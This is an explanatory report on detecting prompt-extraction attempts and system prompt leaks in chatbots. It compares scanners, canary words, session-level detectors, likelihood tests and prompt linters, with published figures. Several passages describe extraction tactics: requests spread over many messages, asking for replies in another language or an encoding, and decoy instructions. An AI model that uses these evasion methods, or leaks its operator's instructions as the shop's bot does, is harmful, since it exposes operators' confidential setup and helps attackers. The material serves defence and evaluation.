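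The policy for combining detectors matters about as much as the detectors themselves. Rebuff raises an alarm if any one of its detectors does, so its recall is at least as high as that of its best detector, but it also raises every detector's false alarms. Vigil requires two of its detectors to agree. Its classifier alone caught 98.6 percent of the attempts and flagged 50 harmless messages. Requiring nearest-neighbour search to agree removed all 50 false alarms, but it also discarded the attacks that only the classifier had recognised. These often had no close match in the store, which is where a classifier is most useful.

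Vigil's recall would have been far lower under a stricter policy. Gakh and Bahsi did not score its default policy, which they describe as requiring YARA, the classifier and nearest-neighbour search to agree. Under that default, the three detectors' combined recall could not have exceeded 0.248, because every detection would have required a YARA match.

The researchers also built their own combination. It raises an alarm if any one of three checks does (Vigil's YARA rules, Vigil's nearest-neighbour search or the rewritten canary word check), or if the classifier and the judge both do. It matched Rebuff's recall of 0.981 with roughly half the false positive rate, 0.016, but a company would have to run two language models on its messages.

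Vigil's false-alarm rate of 0.000 is based on 1,000 messages, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. A rate that high would matter for a busy chatbot that attackers rarely target.

### Newer tests

More recent comparisons cover prompt injection in general, so they are only indirect evidence about extraction. Most found that fixed rules miss many attacks, but their figures vary widely. In *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), 75 hand-written regular expressions had a precision of 99.2 percent but a recall of only 14.1 percent, compared with about 96 percent recall for a trained detector. In *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), regular expressions caught 68.8 percent of attacks and flagged 12.9 percent of harmless texts, while a Protect AI classifier caught 88.8 percent and flagged 7.0 percent. The first set of rules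 was evidently much narrower, but the attacks also differed, so neither recall figure applies to rules in general.

Classifiers' results vary just as much. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On two public collections of prompt injections, the classifier PIGuard caught 92.1 percent of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.3 percent. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2 percent. However, the researchers had asked these models to look for harmful content, and the models might have caught more attacks if asked about injection.

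*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested PIGuard on a different type of injection, aimed at AI agents, and found a recall of only 0.356. Another classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, usually scored attacks higher than harmless text, but its default threshold was too strict for these attacks and its recall was 0.136. Further training closed most of the gap, but it also raised the classifier's false positive rate on harmless Wikipedia text from 0 to 47 percent.

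Akinrele and Gowda likewise found that no detector was best on every test set. Classifiers based on transformers, the design behind most language models, were the strongest overall, but a much simpler model based on word frequencies remained competitive on a set where the harmless messages contained suspicious words. Combining the weighted rules with a classifier gave small improvements in some tests.

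The low cost of fixed rules matters most at very large scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched more than 1.2 billion web pages for injections. It found trained detectors too expensive at that scale and used a list of 3,963 suspicious phrases instead. A company with a few thousand conversations a day has less reason to make that compromise.

### Attempts spread over many messages

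All the scanners described so far check one message at a time. An attacker can ask what guidelines the assistant follows, later ask it to clarify one of them, and then ask for the precise wording. A curious customer might send any one of these messages, so the evidence is in the sequence. A scanner can't check that sequence unless it keeps a record of earlier messages.

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, present AdvGuard, which checks whole sessions. It first gives each message to a trained classifier, which blocks obvious attempts. If the message passes, AdvGuard works through three further steps:

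1. **Similarity graph.** It converts the message into an embedding and finds the most similar earlier message in the session. If their cosine similarity is above a threshold, it links the two. The researchers set the threshold using 10,000 harmless messages, so that ordinary questions would mostly stay unlinked. An attacker who keeps rephrasing the same request creates a growing group of linked messages.
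2. **Statistical filter.** It adds up the similarities on the links in each group. A group of 30 messages has 29 links, so with an average similarity of 0.8 its score is 23.2. Grubbs' test, a standard test for outliers, then checks how many standard deviations the highest score is above the mean.
3. **Graph classifier.** A neural network examines the shape of each outlying group and the strength of its links. It can distinguish a chain, where each message resembles the one before, from a star, where many messages resemble the same one, even if their scores are equal. If it classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

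The third step is there because harmless work can also produce a large group of similar messages, for example when someone asks a chatbot to revise the same paragraph 30 times.

The researchers mixed attacks from four research projects into five streams of harmless messages. AdvGuard caught between 91.14 and 100 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.42 percent of the harmless messages. One of the attacks, LeakAgent, uses a trained model to write its messages. Prompt Guard 2 caught about 35 percent of LeakAgent's attempts, LLM Guard about 71 percent and AdvGuard at least 94 percent. When the harmless messages came from real or realistic conversations, AdvGuard caught 100 percent of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.34 to 3.42 percent of the harmless messages. It took 32.96 milliseconds per message on average, which a customer would hardly notice.

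AdvGuard is a trained system, but the researchers also tested simpler versions of it, including one with a fixed rule in place of the outlier test. That rule flags any group with at least ten messages and a score of at least 0.5. The last three columns give the false positive rate on three sets of conversations:

| Version | Recall | OASST1 | WildChat | ChatAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages only | 69% | 11.5% | 18.3% | 1.9% |
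| Graph with fixed rule | 99.9–100% | 5.6% | 9.5% | 17.7% |
| Graph with outlier test | 99.7–100% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Graph with outlier test and classifier | 100% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.0% |

Looking at the whole session improved recall, even with the fixed rule. The later steps mainly reduced false alarms. So a rule that counts similar messages could be useful, but it would need a trained embedding model to decide which messages are similar, and its threshold would suit some companies' conversations much better than others'.

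The recall figures probably overstate how well AdvGuard would protect a customer service bot. The graph steps begin only when a group contains 30 messages, but conversations in the three sets average between about 4 and 12 turns. The attacks in the test came largely from automated tools that send many variants within one session. A person who extracts the system prompt in three messages would face only the first classifier, which caught 69 percent of the attempts in the table. It caught at least 95 percent in a separate test with more obvious attempts.

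Nayan and colleagues also exclude attackers who spread their messages over several accounts or sessions, and attacks hidden in documents or tool results. All their test messages were in English, and they protected small, open models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.2. AdvGuard does not check the replies, so it cannot detect whether any of the system prompt has leaked.

Rules for whole conversations do not have to be trained. *SpecGuard* (2026) proposes explicit rules about the order of events in a conversation, written so that a program can check them. Its rules are for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety restrictions. A similar rule for extraction might fire when a user asks about the assistant's instructions three times after a refusal. A reviewer could easily see why the rule fired, but the scanner would still have to recognise all three questions, however they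 were worded.

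## How can a scanner tell that a system prompt has leaked?

To find a system prompt leak, a scanner has to compare the bot's replies with the system prompt. This is easy when the bot copies its instructions word for word and gets harder the more the bot changes the wording.

### Shared word sequences

The simplest measure is containment, the share of a protected text's short word sequences that reappear in a reply. With sequences of five words, the formula is:

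`containment = protected text's sequences found in the reply / all sequences in the protected text`

A text of *n* words has *n* − 4 five-word sequences, because one starts at every word except the last four. The shop's refund line, "Offer refunds up to 50 dollars without asking a supervisor for approval", has 12 words and so 8 sequences. The first two are "offer refunds up to 50" and "refunds up to 50 dollars".

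| What the reply contains | Shared sequences | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| The whole line, as in the shop's log | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| The first ten words of the line | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| "I can give you back as much as 50 dollars on my own authority." | 0 of 8 | 0% |

The paraphrase in the last row gives the customer as much information as the first reply, but it shares no sequence of five words with the refund line.

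The result also depends on which text the company protects. The shop's whole system prompt has 31 words and 27 sequences. The logged reply contains 8 of them, so its containment is 30 percent, even though it disclosed a complete instruction. If the prompt had 1,000 words, the same leak would score less than 1 percent. A scanner can avoid this by calculating containment separately for each sentence.

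A stricter rule reports a leak if the reply contains any five-word sequence from the prompt. It catches short leaks from long prompts, but a single chance match causes a false alarm. Requiring a longer sequence reduces chance matches but misses more leaks.

### Gaps, paraphrases and judges

Containment can miss a leak when the assistant adds a few words. Suppose the assistant had written, "I can offer small refunds up to just 50 dollars without ever asking a supervisor for their approval." The reply includes all 12 words of the refund line but never more than four in a row, so its containment is zero.

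The longest common subsequence allows for such gaps. It is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with any number of other words in between. Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, use it to measure how much of a system prompt has leaked:

`score = words in the longest common subsequence / words in the protected text`

The reply with the extra words scores 12/12, or 100 percent. The paraphrase about "my own authority" shares only "50 dollars" with the prompt and scores 2/12, or 17 percent. The threshold has to be fairly high because a long reply can score points for common words such as "to", "a" and "for" that happen to be in the right order. Jawad and Brunel counted a reply as a leak only if it scored above 90 percent.

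Embeddings, which scanners also use to search for known attacks, could recognise the paraphrase by its meaning. But harmless replies can resemble the prompt too. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) measured the similarity between system prompts and a model's replies to extraction attempts, on a scale where 100 means identical. The replies scored 91.0 on average, and they still scored 73.2 when the system prompt was removed and the model had nothing to leak. Any threshold has to fall between those two figures. The paper also reports that a similarity threshold struggles to recognise an English prompt in a French reply when the embedding model was trained mainly on English text.

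Vigil, one of the tools in the previous section, has a scanner that compares the reply with the customer's message instead of with the system prompt. This works only if an attack makes the two differ more than usual. Gakh and Bahsi tested the scanner and could not choose a useful threshold, because the scores for harmless messages varied so widely between 0 and 1.

A model-based judge can read the prompt and the reply and decide whether one paraphrases the other. Jawad and Brunel used both a judge and the longest common subsequence on three of OpenAI's smaller models. They gave each model 30 system prompts of the kind that companies write for customer support or teaching, then sent it 22 polite requests for its instructions. These are the average shares of requests that led to a leak:

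| Model | By longest common subsequence | By the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 54% |

GPT-5-mini evidently described its instructions without copying them. A company that searched its logs only for copied text would have concluded that the model never leaked its prompt.

The judge also makes mistakes. In another test, the researchers put a decoy instruction in front of the real prompt. On GPT-4.1-mini, 51 percent of the attempts produced replies with at least nine-tenths of the prompt's words in order. The judge counted only 21 percent as leaks, so it apparently missed many close copies.

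### A filter against translated leaks

Jawad and Brunel also tested the strict five-word rule as a live filter that withholds any matching reply. They used 59 extraction attempts from a public collection called Raccoon, then repeated them with an added request to answer in a particular language, such as French or Portuguese. The judge decided which replies leaked the prompt.

| Model | Original attempts, no filter | Original attempts, filter | Other language, no filter | Other language, filter |
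|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 5% | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 3% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 18% | 35% | 32% |

On the original attempts, the filter stopped about 95 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's leaks but only 57 percent of GPT-5-mini's. This fits the earlier result, since the filter looks for copied text and GPT-5-mini rarely copies. When the attempts asked for another language, the filter stopped 9 to 35 percent of the leaks. A second set of 30 prompts gave a similar pattern.

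A scanner working on stored logs has time to translate foreign-language replies before comparing them with the system prompt. Jiang and colleagues translated replies in this way when they scored attacks by word overlap. But translating a reply back into English rarely restores the original wording, so the longest common subsequence or a judge would probably work better on translations than a five-word rule.

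Translation is only one way to disguise a leak. Gakh and Bahsi point out that an attacker can have the model reorder, encode or otherwise transform the text, then reverse the change after receiving it. They doubt that any scanner could anticipate every transformation a capable model can perform. A company could add checks for the most common encodings, but a clean result would not prove that nothing leaked.

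### Canary words

With a canary word, the scanner doesn't have to compare the reply with the whole prompt. The check takes four steps:

1. The application generates a random string, for example "7f3a91c4". Vigil does this for each new conversation.
2. It adds the string to the system prompt, usually at the beginning and between special characters.
3. The model receives the prompt and the customer's message, and writes its reply.
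4. The scanner searches the reply for the string and raises an alarm if it finds it.

A random string placed in the system prompt has no meaning, so a harmless reply will almost never contain it by chance. Eight characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, allow more than 4 billion combinations. Searching for one short string also takes much less computation than comparing a reply with a whole prompt. But the method works only if the model copies the string along with the instructions.

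Gakh and Bahsi ran the canary checks of Vigil and Rebuff on the same 11,000 successful attempts to leak a system prompt. Vigil's default check caught none of them, and Rebuff's caught at most 1 percent of the attempts in any class. Moving Vigil's canary word from the start of the prompt to between two sentences made no difference.

Gakh and Bahsi suggest that the model did not treat the canary word as part of its instructions. When an attacker asked for the instructions, it repeated the sentences but left out the canary word. In Vigil, the special characters around the canary word seem to have made this omission more likely, because they resemble the marks programmers put around comments, which computers ignore.

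The researchers then added handling instructions to the end of Rebuff's system prompt. These told the model that the canary word was a secret and that it should include the word only when someone asked for its instructions. The check now worked on every class of attack, though not equally well. The table gives five of the 11 classes:

| Technique | Recall with handling instructions |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.41 |
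| Swapped letters | 0.42 |
| Repeated characters | 0.71 |
| Request to disregard instructions | 0.72 |
| Request to disregard instructions, plus demand for words of agreement | 0.94 |

The average over all 11 classes is 0.72. Recall was lowest for the plain requests, perhaps because they give the model more freedom in how it answers. Some of the misses may not have been leaks. The attempts had worked against the original prompt, but the added instructions could have made some of them fail.

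The new instructions may also have caused some false alarms. Rebuff's other detectors can account for at most 28 of its 34 false alarms, so the canary check must have caused at least 6. Though few, these cases suggest that a model told about a secret string sometimes prints it without being attacked.

All these results come from GPT-3.5-turbo. A newer model might follow the handling instructions more reliably, or it might refuse to print the canary word while still describing the rest of its prompt. A company would need to test the check on its own bot by extracting the prompt on purpose and looking for the canary word.

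Even a well-designed canary would have missed the leak at the kitchenware shop. The assistant disclosed one sentence from the end of its prompt, and nothing would have led it to include a random string as well. Gakh and Bahsi write that searching replies for the prompt's own text takes more computation than checking for a canary, but still works when the model leaves the canary out. The two checks complement each other because a canary alarm is strong evidence of a leak and a text search can also catch a single copied sentence.

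### PromptKeeper's likelihood test

PromptKeeper, a defence that Jiang and colleagues published in December 2024, measures how predictable the reply is to a model given the system prompt. It does not compare the wording or meaning of the reply and the prompt.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it calculates a probability for each. If the model is repeating its system prompt, even in translation, the prompt makes the next token easier to predict. PromptKeeper averages the logarithms of the probabilities:

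`M = (log p1 + log p2 + ... + log pn) / n`

Here p1 is the probability of the first token, given the system prompt and the customer's message. Each later probability is also conditional on the preceding tokens. M is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the reply.

Before the bot goes into service, the company has the model write two sets of replies. For the first set the model receives the system prompt and real users' questions. For the second it receives no system prompt and only questions unrelated to it. The company calculates M for every reply and draws a curve for each set, showing how common each value is. When a new reply arrives, PromptKeeper compares the heights of the two curves at that reply's value of M:

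`ratio = height of the "with prompt" curve / height of the "without prompt" curve`

Suppose the heights are 1.8 and 0.3. The ratio is 6, so the reply looks much more like one written with the prompt than without it, and PromptKeeper treats it as a leak. The company sets the cut-off by deciding what share of leaks it is willing to miss. Jiang and colleagues chose 5 percent. Their paper calls a missed leak a "false positive" instead of the usual "false negative", because the test starts by assuming that the reply leaks.

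When PromptKeeper finds a leak, it has the model write a new reply with a harmless dummy prompt of about the same length, rather than refuse to answer. A refusal could itself give information away. In one test, the researchers asked a bot whose prompt limited emails to 100 words to repeat guesses at the limit, from 20 to 200. A version that withheld leaking replies did so only for guesses near 100, which revealed the number. With the dummy prompt, the bot repeated every guess, so the attacker learned nothing. A live five-word filter that visibly blocks replies could have the same weakness, but a scanner that reads stored logs does not, because the attacker never sees its alarms.

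The main test used 79 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised chatbots. One attack consisted of 16 known extraction attempts. In the other, the attacker asked ordinary questions about what the bot could do, and a trained model reconstructed the prompt from the answers. The table gives the similarity between the real prompt and what the attacker obtained from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Lower is better for the company:

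| Defence | Extraction attempts | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Similarity threshold, then a new reply | 78.7 | 89.1 |
| PromptKeeper | 73.1 | 85.0 |
| No system prompt to leak | 73.2 | 83.0 |

PromptKeeper reduced the success of extraction attempts to the level seen with a model that had no system prompt. Against ordinary questions, it removed about three-quarters of the attacker's advantage. The similarity threshold removed less than a quarter, because no single answer has to look much like the prompt. Results for Mistral 7B, a second small model, were similar for extraction attempts and somewhat weaker for ordinary questions.

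The method needs the probability of every token, which seriously limits its practical use. Companies that run an open model themselves can get these probabilities, but many chatbots use a commercial model over the internet, and the provider may not supply them. Jiang and colleagues note that OpenAI gave the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens at each step. A company would also have to prepare new curves whenever the system prompt changed, which is a lot of work for a bot that builds a new prompt for each question. The researchers suggest storing curves for a fixed set of prompt templates, or estimating the probabilities with a smaller model, but they leave the second idea for future work.

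PromptKeeper may also not measure the right thing. It tests whether the prompt influenced the reply, but an instruction such as "be friendly and brief" should influence every reply without any reply disclosing it. The researchers checked for this by having GPT-4 rate how well the replies still followed the prompt, and they report a better balance between secrecy and following the prompt than the other defences.

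Several newer defences change the prompt instead of checking the reply. Jawad and Brunel describe two from 2025, ProxyPrompt and Prompt Obfuscation, which replace the system prompt with a version that works for the model but is of little use to anyone who extracts it. These often require access to the model's internals. Their own method, PSM, needs only ordinary access over the internet. It adds a short protective text to the end of the prompt and improves it by trial and error:

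1. A language model proposes five protective texts.
2. A program tests each with 50 extraction attempts and some harmless questions.
3. It scores the leaks by longest common subsequence, with a heavy penalty for protective texts that make the harmless answers worse.
4. The language model sees the best candidates and their scores, and proposes five more.

After ten rounds, PSM keeps the best text. On the attempts that asked for another language, the judge found leaks in at most 9 percent, compared with up to 48 percent for the five-word filter. Paraphrased leaks also fell, which is encouraging because the scoring in step 3 mostly misses paraphrases. But some leaks remained, and Jawad and Brunel did not test attacks spread over several messages, so a company using PSM would still have reason to scan replies.

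### Replies that may repeat the prompt

Suppose a customer asks the kitchenware shop about returns, and the assistant answers, "Customers may return goods within 14 days." This sentence is in the system prompt word for word, so its containment is 100 percent. It is also correct, and the same information is public on the shop's help pages. A live five-word filter would withhold this answer but let through the false answer in the log, "You can return it within 30 days."

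Some prompts give the bot exact replies to use. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a prompt that requires the reply "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request" when a user asks about somebody else. The reply has seven words, so a bot will set off the five-word rule every time it follows this instruction.

A company can prevent many of these false alarms by marking each sentence of the prompt as public or protected, then checking replies only against the protected ones. At the shop, the manager might mark the refund line as protected and the return period as public. For a long prompt, a program could help by removing from the check every five-word sequence that also appears on the help pages. But it would miss policies that are worded differently in the prompt and on the help pages, so someone should still read the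 result.

Comparing meanings makes the problem worse, because any correct answer about returns will resemble the instruction about returns, whatever words the bot chooses. PromptKeeper may also wrongly flag a good answer as a leak, because the prompt helps the model predict that answer. Canary words cause far fewer false alarms, since the bot can state a policy without printing the random string.

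The published tests probably underestimate these false alarms for a customer service bot. The system prompt in Gakh and Bahsi's study contained only a short list of things the assistant could do with documents, and no company policies. Jawad and Brunel measured how their protective text affected answers to harmless questions, but did not report how many harmless answers the five-word filter withheld. A company could easily estimate its own false alarm rate by running the filter over a few hundred ordinary conversations and reading everything it flags.

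### Whether the prompt should be secret

Security specialists disagree about how much a leak matters. OWASP's 2025 guidance says that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" or used as a security control. If a leak exposes passwords or user permissions, the mistake was to put passwords in the prompt or to let the language model enforce permissions that ordinary software should have checked. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a bot's rules by using it, without seeing the exact wording. The guidance also links to public collections of leaked system prompts.

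OWASP replaced this guidance in August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new edition renames the risk "Hidden Context Exposure" and extends it to everything the model receives but the user does not see, including tool descriptions and retrieved documents. OWASP advises assuming that attackers can discover all of this. It treats exposure mainly as making other attacks easier, for example by showing attackers which tools to target.

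SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a possible prompt leak at a company that gives its best customers a separate support service. The system prompt contains the code that identifies these customers, so an attacker who extracts the code can pose as one of them. Hiding the code better would help a little, but checking each customer's status in the account system would solve the problem.

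One reason to keep a system prompt secret is commercial. Jiang and colleagues argue that a system prompt can be worth more to a company than the model, because competitors can use the same model but don't have the prompt. Gakh and Bahsi note that people also buy and sell prompts, as do Jawad and Brunel. For a company whose product consists largely of its prompt, a leak is a loss even if it exposes no passwords or customer data.

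Gakh and Bahsi believe companies should guard the prompts of bots that can take consequential actions, such as shopping on a customer's behalf, because a leak may reveal how the application works and help with later attacks. They acknowledge other researchers' view that prompts should not count as secrets because attackers eventually get past every protection.

OWASP's position seems stronger on security. The five-word filter missed most translated leaks, and the improved canary check missed more than a quarter of the attempts, so a company that relies on a secret prompt to protect money or data is taking a large risk. If the shop must never refund more than 50 dollars without approval, its payment software should enforce the limit. The commercial argument still holds, because a company can reasonably want to keep a prompt private without relying on that privacy for safety.

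Leak detection still has a use under either position. OWASP's 2025 guidance recommends an independent system that inspects the bot's output, and SecureFlag advises companies to log extraction attempts and review replies. SecureFlag also rates exposures from informational to critical, depending on what the hidden text contains and how far the application relies on its secrecy. A scanner can apply the same scale if the company grades each protected sentence in advance. An alarm about a leaked password should go to someone who can change it immediately, while a leak of "Be friendly and brief" can be reported later or not at all.

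## What can be checked in a system prompt before the bot goes live?

A company can look for faults in the system prompt before any customer uses the bot. A prompt linter automates this search with structural checks.

The idea of a linter for prompts is only a few years old. *Building Your Own Product Copilot* (2023) suggested one that would compare prompts with a team's own best practices. In *PromptSet* (2024), Pister, Paul and colleagues collected more than 61,000 prompts from open-source Python programs, found that they lacked effective checks of this kind, and also proposed a linter. Programmers have since published several prompt linters.

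### From a prompt to a list of warnings

A linter obtains the prompt, splits it into parts, applies its rules and reports the results.

Obtaining the prompt can take work, because many companies assemble it from pieces when the bot runs. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) analysed the system prompts of three programming assistants. One of these, Google's Gemini CLI, builds its prompt from separate functions, and its settings control which sections appear, so Mason had to write a program to put the pieces together. A linter that reads the pieces one at a time can't find a conflict between two of them.

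Mason's software then turns the prompt into a tree of sections, which contain paragraphs, lists, single instructions and blocks of code. It labels each part by purpose, such as safety or tool use, based partly on the heading above it. Splitting the text also lets a linter skip samples that are not instructions to the model. *promptproof*, a linter with 31 rules, flagged polite phrases inside such samples until its developer corrected this.

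*PromptLint* reports a severity for each finding and, where possible, a line number. Its sample report labels the prompt's estimated cost "info", a vague word on line 1 "warn", and a phrase typical of prompt injection on line 5 "critical". The program also returns a number that other software can read, so a company can block the release of any prompt with a critical finding.

The first run on a large collection of prompts may produce hundreds of warnings. promptproof can store these as a baseline and then report only new ones. It matches old warnings by the content of the line, because line numbers change whenever somebody inserts a paragraph.

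### The shop's prompt under six rules

A linter would find almost nothing to flag in the kitchenware shop's 31-word prompt. The prompt contains no placeholders, credentials, dates or links, and its longest sentence has 12 words, below PromptLint's limit of 40. PromptLint would probably flag the lack of headings.

Suppose that the manager expands the prompt and produces this draft:

```
 1  # Role
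 2  You are the assistant of a kitchenware shop. Be friendly and brief.
 3  # Policies
 4  Customers may return goods within {RETURN_DAYS} days.
 5  Offer refunds up to 50 dollars without asking a supervisor for approval.
 6  Delivery is free until 31 December 2025.
 7  # Tools
 8  Look up orders with the key KW-4415-9082-7730.
 9  # Style
10  Give customers a thorough explanation of every policy.
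11  Offer some help with recipes.
```

A linter with six common types of rule could report the following in October 2026:

| Line | Severity | Finding | Left for a person to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Warning | No "Handover" section | Whether the shop has set this up elsewhere |
| 4 | Error | Unfilled placeholder | Whether this is the final prompt or a template |
| 6 | Warning | Date in the past | Whether the offer still applies |
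| 8 | Error | Possible credential | Whether the string is a working key |
| 2 and 10 | Warning | "Brief" and "thorough" | Whether the bot can follow both |
| 11 | Info | Vague word "some" | Whether the wording needs to be more exact |

The simplest rules check for required sections. The documentation of *promptlint*, a separate tool from PromptLint, gives an example rule that searches for the heading "## Team:" and warns if it is missing. A heading with nothing under it would pass. The linter *familiar*, which checks instruction files, treats an empty file as an error but a missing section only as a warning. The next section covers missing handover rules.

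A placeholder is a gap that software should fill before the model receives the prompt. Katta's *Static Lint Rules for Your LLM Prompts (Before They Hit Production)* describes a rule that catches leftover markers such as "TODO" and names in curly brackets. If the linter runs on the finished prompt, a leftover marker is one of the few findings that hardly need checking. Line 4 as it stands gives the assistant no return period to quote, so it might well guess one.

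Credential rules search for known password and key formats. The shop's key would match only if someone had written a pattern for its format. The rules miss passwords made of ordinary words, which have no format to match. They also miss a key that a program stores in two halves and joins later, because neither half matches.

A program can check whether a date in the prompt has passed and whether a linked page still exists. It can't determine whether an old date is a mistake, since "the shop opened on 3 May 1998" will never need updating. Facts can also go out of date without any date in the text. If the shop changes its return period, the "14 days" in the prompt becomes false, and the program can't detect that from the text.

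*Prompt Linting*, a blog post on tianpan.co, describes rules that detect conflicts using pairs of opposites, such as brief and detailed or formal and casual. A rule fires if a prompt contains instructions from both sides of a pair. Lines 2 and 10 would trigger one, but they don't strictly contradict each other, since the manager may want brief small talk and thorough explanations of policies. The draft should probably make that clear.

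Vague wording is the least certain of the six. PromptLint's list includes "some", "stuff", "maybe" and "good". A pattern that doesn't match whole words would also find "good" inside "goods" on line 4. promptproof leaves vague wording for the author to rewrite. It makes automatic corrections only where it treats the right answer as unambiguous, such as replacing "in order to" with "to".

PromptLint can also correct a prompt automatically, deleting polite phrases to save money and lines that match its patterns for prompt injection. If the shop's prompt contained the instruction "End by saying thank you", deleting "thank you" would leave the instruction incomplete. Worse, a line that quotes an attack so that the bot can recognise it might match an injection pattern, and PromptLint would then delete a defence.

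### Defects that leave no mark in the text

The taxonomy by Tian and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much lies outside a linter's reach. It lists 27 types of prompt defect in six groups: specification and intent, input and content, structure and formatting, context and memory, performance and efficiency, and maintainability and engineering. It does not sort them by whether a rule could detect them, but the descriptions make it possible to do so:

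| Where the evidence is | Examples from the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| In the prompt's text | An unclosed code block, excessive length, an exposed key, no stated output format |
| In the text, but open to interpretation | Ambiguous or conflicting instructions, too many tasks at once, irrelevant material |
| In other files | Copies of a prompt that no longer match, missing tests, a reply format that the company's software can't read |
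| In outside knowledge | False statements, instructions that do not reflect what the company wants |
| In conversations | Malicious messages, instructions the model forgets, earlier messages that no longer fit in its input |

A linter can check the first row reliably and make suggestions about the second, but it needs access to more than the prompt to check the third. *ailint-core*, for example, has 15 rules that read one document at a time and three that compare files. It can also run a language-model check if the company switches it on.

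Even conflicting instructions can be hard to recognise from words alone. The taxonomy's example is a request for a code summary "with extensive detail". A rule could flag prompts that contain both "summary" and "detail", but it would also flag a reasonable request for a summary followed by the details.

Tian and colleagues define a defect as a failure in a particular setting, which includes the model, its input length limit, and the standard for acceptable answers. The same prompt can therefore be too long for one model and fine for another. They recommend prompt-level checks, which examine the instructions, and model-level checks, which run the instructions on realistic inputs and count the failures. Covering the bottom row of the table requires model-level checks or logs.

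### 407 prompts from 62 vendors

Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, ran PromptLint and their own rules on 407 files of real system prompts from 62 vendors. They gathered the files between 17 June and 11 July 2026 by merging four public collections that volunteers maintain, leaving out material such as tool definitions and readme files. Some files were nearly identical, so the merged collection contains about 370 different prompts.

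Of these files, 155 are for chat assistants, 108 for programming assistants and 99 for narrow or embedded assistants. The rest are for autonomous agents, app builders and search tools. The prompts for chat assistants average 5,630 words, about 180 times the length of the shop's prompt. Customer service is not one of the categories, so the results may not apply to a typical support bot.

PromptLint's four most common warnings each fired on more than three-quarters of the files:

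| Warning | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Long sentences | 95% |
| Vague quantities | 87% |
| Inconsistent terms | 81% |
| Weak or passive wording | 78% |

A warning about long sentences that applies to 95 percent of prompts does little to separate good prompts from bad ones. The number of long sentences also had a 0.99 correlation with prompt length, so the rule mostly measured length. It agreed only weakly with a second tool's sentence analysis (rank correlation 0.20) because the tools divided lists and code differently. For example, a long list without full stops can be counted as one very long sentence.

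The credential rule flagged four files. Patsakis and colleagues read all four and found instructions for handling access tokens and settings but no credentials, so all four alarms were false. The study does not show how many real credentials the rule would catch. PromptLint's documentation for version 1.3.0 describes no credential rule, so the researchers may have used a different version or another tool with the same name. They also found that the security rules wrongly flagged prompts that quote attacks to defend against them.

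Their own rules looked for pairs of instructions that might conflict:

| Pair in the same file | Files |
|---|---|
| Be concise, and be thorough | 286 |
| Avoid lists, and use lists, tables or similar formatting | 116 |
| Ask clarifying questions, and do not ask | 85 |
| Safety policy, and unrestricted content | 15 |

By this count, 70 percent of the files contain instructions to be both brief and thorough. Patsakis and colleagues warn that the flags "do not prove local contradiction", because the rules only check that both kinds of language occur somewhere in the file. A prompt of several thousand words can include instructions to give short answers in chat and thorough ones in reports without contradicting itself. A stricter rule could require both instructions to be in the same section, but it would miss contradictions between distant parts of the prompt.

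Another rule counted details that are likely to go out of date, such as links, dates, version numbers and model names. A 34,900-word prompt for Anthropic's Cowork agent had 922 of them, but 753 were mentions of the same 15 model names. The rule did not check whether any of the details were wrong.

The study's main finding is that system prompts consist largely of operating instructions. A simple classifier assigned each block of text to the category whose typical words it matched best. It put 58 percent of the words under tools and procedures and about 5 percent under safety policy. The researchers tested the classifier on six blocks from each of eight categories, comparing its answers with reference labels. It was right on 35 of the 48 blocks, a precision of 73 percent, but on only four of six in each of the two categories above. The 73 percent is provisional because the researchers used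 automated scoring instead of independent human readers.

The origin of the files raises further doubts. People outside the companies extracted or reconstructed 376 of the 407, and 341 appear in only one of the four collections. Anthropic itself published the other 31. For five Anthropic models, the researchers could compare a leaked prompt with the published one. In four cases the leaked file contained 76 to 94 percent of the published text's five-word sequences, and in the fifth only 38 percent. The leaked versions were also 6.6 times as long as the published ones on average, and the comparison does not confirm that the extra text is genuine.

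### Contradictions between individual instructions

Mason's program, Arbiter, compares individual parts of a prompt, which makes its findings more specific. Mason divided the 1,490-line prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into 56 blocks and labelled them by hand. The labels give each block's topic and whether it requires something, forbids something, gives advice or states a fact.

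Arbiter then applies five rules to pairs of blocks. The rule for direct contradictions looks for a requirement and a prohibition on the same topic. Checking every combination would take about 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 comparisons, but most pairs are unrelated, and skipping them leaves between 100 and 200.

Mason found 21 problems:

- Four were direct contradictions. One part of the prompt told the assistant to always use its to-do list, while the instructions for saving code changes told it never to.
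- Thirteen were repetitions of the same rule in slightly different words. These were harmless at the time, but someone could later change one copy and forget the others.
- Two left the priority between instructions unclear.
- Two depended on something that the prompt did not state.

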